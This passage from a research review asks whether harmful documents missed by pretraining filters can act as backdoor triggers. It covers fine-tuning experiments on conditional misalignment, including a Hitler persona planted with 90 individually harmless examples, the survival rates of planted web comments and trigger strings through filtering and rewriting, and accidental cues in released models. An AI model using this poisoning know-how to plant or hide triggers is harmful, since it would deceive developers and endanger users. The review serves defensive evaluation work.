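Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model in which training prefers small changes. If the task and the trigger always appear together, the model can attribute the behaviour to either, and attributing it to the task takes a smaller change. Good examples of the same task rule that out. The share of the behaviour that the trigger then brings out in ordinary conversation is

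L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of harmful and clean examples, q is how closely the clean ones resemble the harmful ones (from 0 to 1), and a and c are how strongly training resists changes tied to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 harmful examples alone give a response of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 harmful examples, the response never exceeds about 6%, however much clean data there is.

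The formula includes a minimum number of harmful examples, like part (a) of the usual explanation, but in the formula clean data helps the backdoor. The same process might explain why GPT-4o gave worse answers to the question about a wish when fine-tuned on intermediate mixtures, although nobody has tested this.

### Good data added afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on ordinary conversations. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the code-like prompt, however, about ten of its 2,400 answers (0.41%) were still misaligned, all in response to two of the eight questions, whereas the original model gave no misaligned answers.

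They present this as a failure of the later training, and a standard test would have missed the remaining problem. But the later conversations greatly weakened the conditional behaviour, even though they weren't about code. The rate was 0.41%, compared with 22% to 25% when the conversations were mixed in with the code. As in the pretraining experiments, the order of the data mattered, and clean text had an effect even when it didn't contain the trigger.

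Other evidence on this point is mixed. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment on ordinary questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported very rapid recovery at first, but attributed much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which safety training on conversations removed misalignment from conversational tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

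### Triggers that nobody intended

Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational version of the insecure-code dataset, which had seemed harmless, produced conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, while GPT-4o was hardly affected.

They found the same problem with inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model won't show it without the instruction. The instruction became a trigger, and so did others that looked quite different. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's persona when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in some models. Training on a model's own answers weakened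 these effects, as did including its reasoning, but neither removed them.

The role-playing experiment also used the smallest share of planted examples in this group. Ninety examples, about 3% of the data, contained biographical details that matched Hitler, such as a favourite composer, and each included a request for an unusual answer format. The other 3,000 were ordinary. Without inoculation, the resulting models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Each detail was harmless by itself, so a filter that scores each document separately for harm would probably have let them all through.

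### From fine-tuning to missed documents

Dubiński and colleagues think their results apply beyond fine-tuning. They write that in realistic training, misaligned examples, whether accidental or planted, are diluted with benign data, and that this "may lead to conditional misalignment", with cues from those examples acting as triggers. They include pretraining in this claim, which is an extrapolation because they ran no pretraining experiments.

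These fine-tuning experiments differ greatly from pretraining on filtered data. Their main mixtures contained 5% to 90% harmful data, while the filter in the opening section's example left 0.01%. The role-playing models were trained on their 90 examples seven times, whereas a pretraining run may process a document the filter missed only once. The experiments also started from finished assistants and ended soon after the harmful data, with no further post-training except in those that deliberately added it. The one close pretraining comparison, by Tice and colleagues, found only a small effect from misaligned documents spread throughout training.

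The datasets were also unusually consistent. Every fish recipe was poisonous, so the model had no safe ones to learn from. On the web, a few hundred poisonous fish recipes would be mixed with a vast number of safe ones, and the penalty calculation would favour the rule that poison is rare everywhere. It would favour a conditional rule only if the poisonous recipes shared a narrower feature, such as being for one obscure dish.

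Such a feature would be hard to find. Dubiński and colleagues chose fish and Python prompts because they knew what was in the training data, but a developer testing for the effects of missed documents doesn't have that knowledge. Good behaviour on general questions would be weak evidence that the model behaves well in contexts nobody thought to test.

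## Real corpora: what filters miss and whether the misses cluster

A few hundred missed documents could act like backdoor documents only if they share a feature that is rare in the rest of the corpus. Developers can't easily tell whether real misses share such a feature, because they usually test filters on labelled documents, and the misses are in unlabelled web text.

### Published miss rates

O'Brien and colleagues give the most specific figure. Their blocklist of 6,178 terms caught 98.0% of the test documents on the targeted biology, so it missed about one in fifty. It caught 98.2% on a second test set, which added web pages.

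That doesn't show that the blocklist works equally well on web text, because the researchers drew those web pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them. Consistent with this, both test sets imply about 194 missed documents, which means that every miss was a scientific paper or a machine-written rewrite of one. The miss rate on ordinary web pages could be much higher than 2%. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled documents are almost all papers, and they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to add variety. But a rewritten paper probably contains more technical vocabulary than a forum post on the same subject.

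Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write some. The harmful ones answered weapons-related questions, and the harmless ones answered ordinary science questions. The classifier they chose got an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful documents the classifier catches) with precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful), so a score of 0.94 is compatible with missing anywhere from 0% to 11% of the harmful documents.

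A classifier that needs more compute scored 0.96 on the same documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step on the real corpus, the filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. If the ranking of the two classifiers didn't carry over to a real corpus, a miss rate measured on synthetic documents might not either.

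With the chosen filter, the model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance score on the weapons questions. Documents the filter missed may be one reason, but the model could also have worked out some answers from harmless science text that the filter correctly left in.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its document classifier scored 0.94 on real educational web pages labeled by another language model. The study also simulated worse classifiers by flipping labels at random, and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Random flips scatter the errors, so the result shows that misses matter for knowledge, but not whether clustered misses matter more.

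### Why misses might come in groups

A classifier tends to give similar scores to similar documents, so if it misses one document because of a feature such as unfamiliar slang, it will probably miss others that share that feature. These misses therefore enter the corpus as a cluster.

This argument is sound, but the feature that caused a miss may not be useful as a trigger. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist passes documents that contain fewer than two of its terms. All of its misses share that feature, but so does about 92% of their pretraining corpus (some 375 million documents). Harmful text that gets through because it uses plain language competes with an enormous amount of ordinary text. Clustering matters only when the shared feature is also rare among harmless documents, as a code word or an obscure subject would be.

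One result in *Shaping capabilities* hints that classifier errors follow patterns. A small classifier labelled a set of documents, and a much larger one trained on those labels. The larger one did consistently worse than the small one, although it should have averaged out the errors if they were random. When both classified single tokens instead of documents, the larger one did better than the small one. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since there are many more tokens than documents to learn from.

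*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers audited four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two were classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The researchers ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences as unsafe.

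The apparent misses fell into recognisable categories. For one guardrail, 69% of the misses concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. For another, the largest categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. A third classified 2,948 sentences as representation and toxicity, which three of the four filters target.

A filter can also miss abuse because its word list lacks the relevant terms. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The slur list flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. Stranisci and colleagues attribute its lower rate for transgender people to a lack of vocabulary related to them. The slur list's misses would presumably cluster in abuse that uses that vocabulary.

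Many of the apparent misses may be harmless. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but they agreed with each other only moderately. The number of misses and the categories they fall into therefore depend heavily on who does the labelling. The categories are also very broad. "Privacy" covers a huge amount of harmless text, so the audit supports the claim that misses share features, but not that those features are rare.

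### Removing harmless text raises the harmful share

Research on dialect mostly concerns the opposite error, the removal of harmless text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American Language from sources such as social media, hip hop lyrics and dialogues, partly because a widely used blocklist was already known to remove such text disproportionately. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared seven filters on sentences that named people. One of these filters, a list of sexual terms, removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men.

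Wrongly removing harmless documents can also increase the influence of the harmful ones a filter misses, because harmless text counteracts them. If a filter removes half of the harmless documents about some group but misses the few harmful ones, the harmful share of documents about that group nearly doubles. A stricter filter could therefore miss fewer harmful documents overall but make those it misses more influential in some contexts.

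Stranisci and Hardmeier found that each filter targets some kinds of harm and overlooks others, so the contexts at risk will differ between models. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers had not released the code needed to reproduce their filtering. As a result, outsiders usually can't work out which kinds of harm a given model's filter overlooked.

### What survives filtering and rewriting

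Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus by inserting comments into archived pages. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.13% of all crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the final corpus.

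Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text. The filters checked for things like repetition, language and writing quality, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. A separate filter for harmful content might catch more, but the planted comments averaged under 40 words, so a classifier that scores whole pages could easily miss them. The estimate also depends on one open filtering pipeline and may be too high if websites block automated posts.

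Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 250 to 310 documents for each kind of planted text, asking for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. The last column applies their survival rates to 250 documents:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting | Out of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% | 163 |
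| A harmful answer | 70.0% | 175 |
| The trigger string that came with the harmful answer | 6.7% | 17 |
| Random characters | 1.2% | 3 |

Rewriting would almost eliminate a gibberish backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted. Of the 250 documents with harmful answers, at least 158 would lose the trigger but keep the answer, so they would no longer plant a backdoor but would still be harmful text.

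Missed documents that look natural are therefore more likely than rare strings to survive this kind of rewriting, but they usually face more competing evidence, so the documents a model learns from most easily are the least likely to survive. A shared tone or dialect would probably not survive either, since the instruction asked for encyclopaedic English, although Graf and colleagues didn't test that. In a rewritten corpus, the feature that missed documents most likely share is their subject. Rewriting doesn't protect a model if its developer also trains it on the original pages.

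### Released models that respond to accidental cues

A released model can learn a trigger that nobody planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant, to accidental patterns in its post-training data. Developers assemble such data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If a chunk has an unusual format or vocabulary, the model can learn to associate that feature with that behaviour.

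About 250 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's full training dataset, less than 0.03%, asked when someone had invented a thing they did not invent, and the answers corrected the mistake. The finished model's answers also rejected true statements in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Another 220 prompts taught the model that the research institute Ai2 had created it, and its outputs sometimes credited Ai2 with creating other companies' models too.

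Style also worked as a cue. Formal vocabulary in a prompt could make the model write code that nobody had requested. One such word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Adding mathematical typesetting commands to problems made the model use a particular Python package 50% more often. It had no access to that package, so it made up the output and got more answers wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had not removed this behavior.

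Murray and colleagues also retrained models to test what caused the rejected inventions. Removing corrections of false claims reduced the error, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims. The second change is close to the direct test of competing evidence that is missing for pretraining, because it keeps the cue the same while increasing the number of examples with a different response.

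Murray and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that followed 93% of such problems in its training data. When they varied the number of examples with and without the phrase, the model's use of it rose and fell accordingly, as the formula k/(k + m) would predict.

Murray and colleagues found similar oddities in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 tries when they asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when they asked "2+5=7?". The developers of these models don't publish their training data, so the cause is unknown. The researchers used an automated search for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter one.

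All the traced examples come from post-training, where a few hundred prompts have much more influence than the same number of web pages. They show that accidental groups of documents can act as triggers in a real product, but not that documents missed by a pretraining filter have done so.

### An illustration with 250 missed documents

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a filter misses 250 harmful documents and leaves a corpus of 100 million. The harmful share within their context depends on what they have in common:

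| How the 250 documents are grouped | All documents in the same context | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, with nothing in common | 100 million | 0.00025% |
| Ten in each of 25 niches | 2,000 per niche | 0.5% |
| All in one niche | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| All in that niche, after the filter removed half of its harmless documents | 1,125 | 22% |
| All containing a string found nowhere else | 250 | 100% |

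If the formula held exactly, a base model that samples its answers would show the harmful behaviour at these rates in each context. Real rates could be lower, because 250 documents may be too few to teach a complex behaviour and post-training may suppress it. They could be higher if a user's prompt resembles the harmful documents more than it resembles the rest of the niche.

A developer could turn this into a check by grouping the missed documents, counting the harmless documents that share each group's context, and testing the trained model in that context.

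The developer first has to find some misses. Random sampling would find too few, since a sample of a million documents from this corpus would contain only two or three of the 250. Better places to look are documents that scored just below the filter's threshold, documents that a different kind of classifier flags, and documents that resemble known harmful ones. Each of these methods systematically misses some kinds of documents, so the sample may leave out the group that matters. This step needs validation on web text, where even the original filters' miss rates are uncertain.

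The misses could be grouped with a method like the one Murray and colleagues used to trace behaviour in Tülu 3. A language model describes each prompt and each response with ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and their tool then clusters the phrases that describe prompts. They found that clustering whole prompts mixed up subject and style, while clustering short descriptions kept them separate. Their retraining experiments confirmed that some of the patterns in the data caused the behaviour, but only in post-training. Web pages are longer and more varied than prompts, and describing every page in a corpus of 100 million would be expensive.

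The counting step has the weakest support. Exact strings are easy to count, but a topic or style has no clear boundary, so the count depends on where the developer draws it. If the niche in the example had 20,000 documents instead of 2,000, the harmful share would fall from 12.5% to 1.25%. The model's boundary may also differ from the developer's, as it did in Mai and Kaczér's experiments. The prediction that the harmful share sets the rate of misbehaviour comes from a two-parameter model, and the evidence for it is mainly from fine-tuning.

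Testing the model in the suspect context is the best-supported step. It worked for Dubiński and colleagues, although they already knew the right cue. The test should compare prompts from the niche with similar prompts from outside it. It also needs enough samples, because if the model misbehaves 1% of the time, it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The wording should vary too, because small edits sharply changed Haiku's answers. Some prompts should be short and have no preceding context, because Murray and colleagues found that almost any added context made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true inventions, even when that context consisted of more rejections.

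A small pretraining experiment could test the whole check. One team would choose several niches and let harmful documents through in each, so that they made up 1% of one niche, 10% of another and 50% of a third. A second team, without being told which niches these were, would then try to find them and predict how often the model misbehaves in each.
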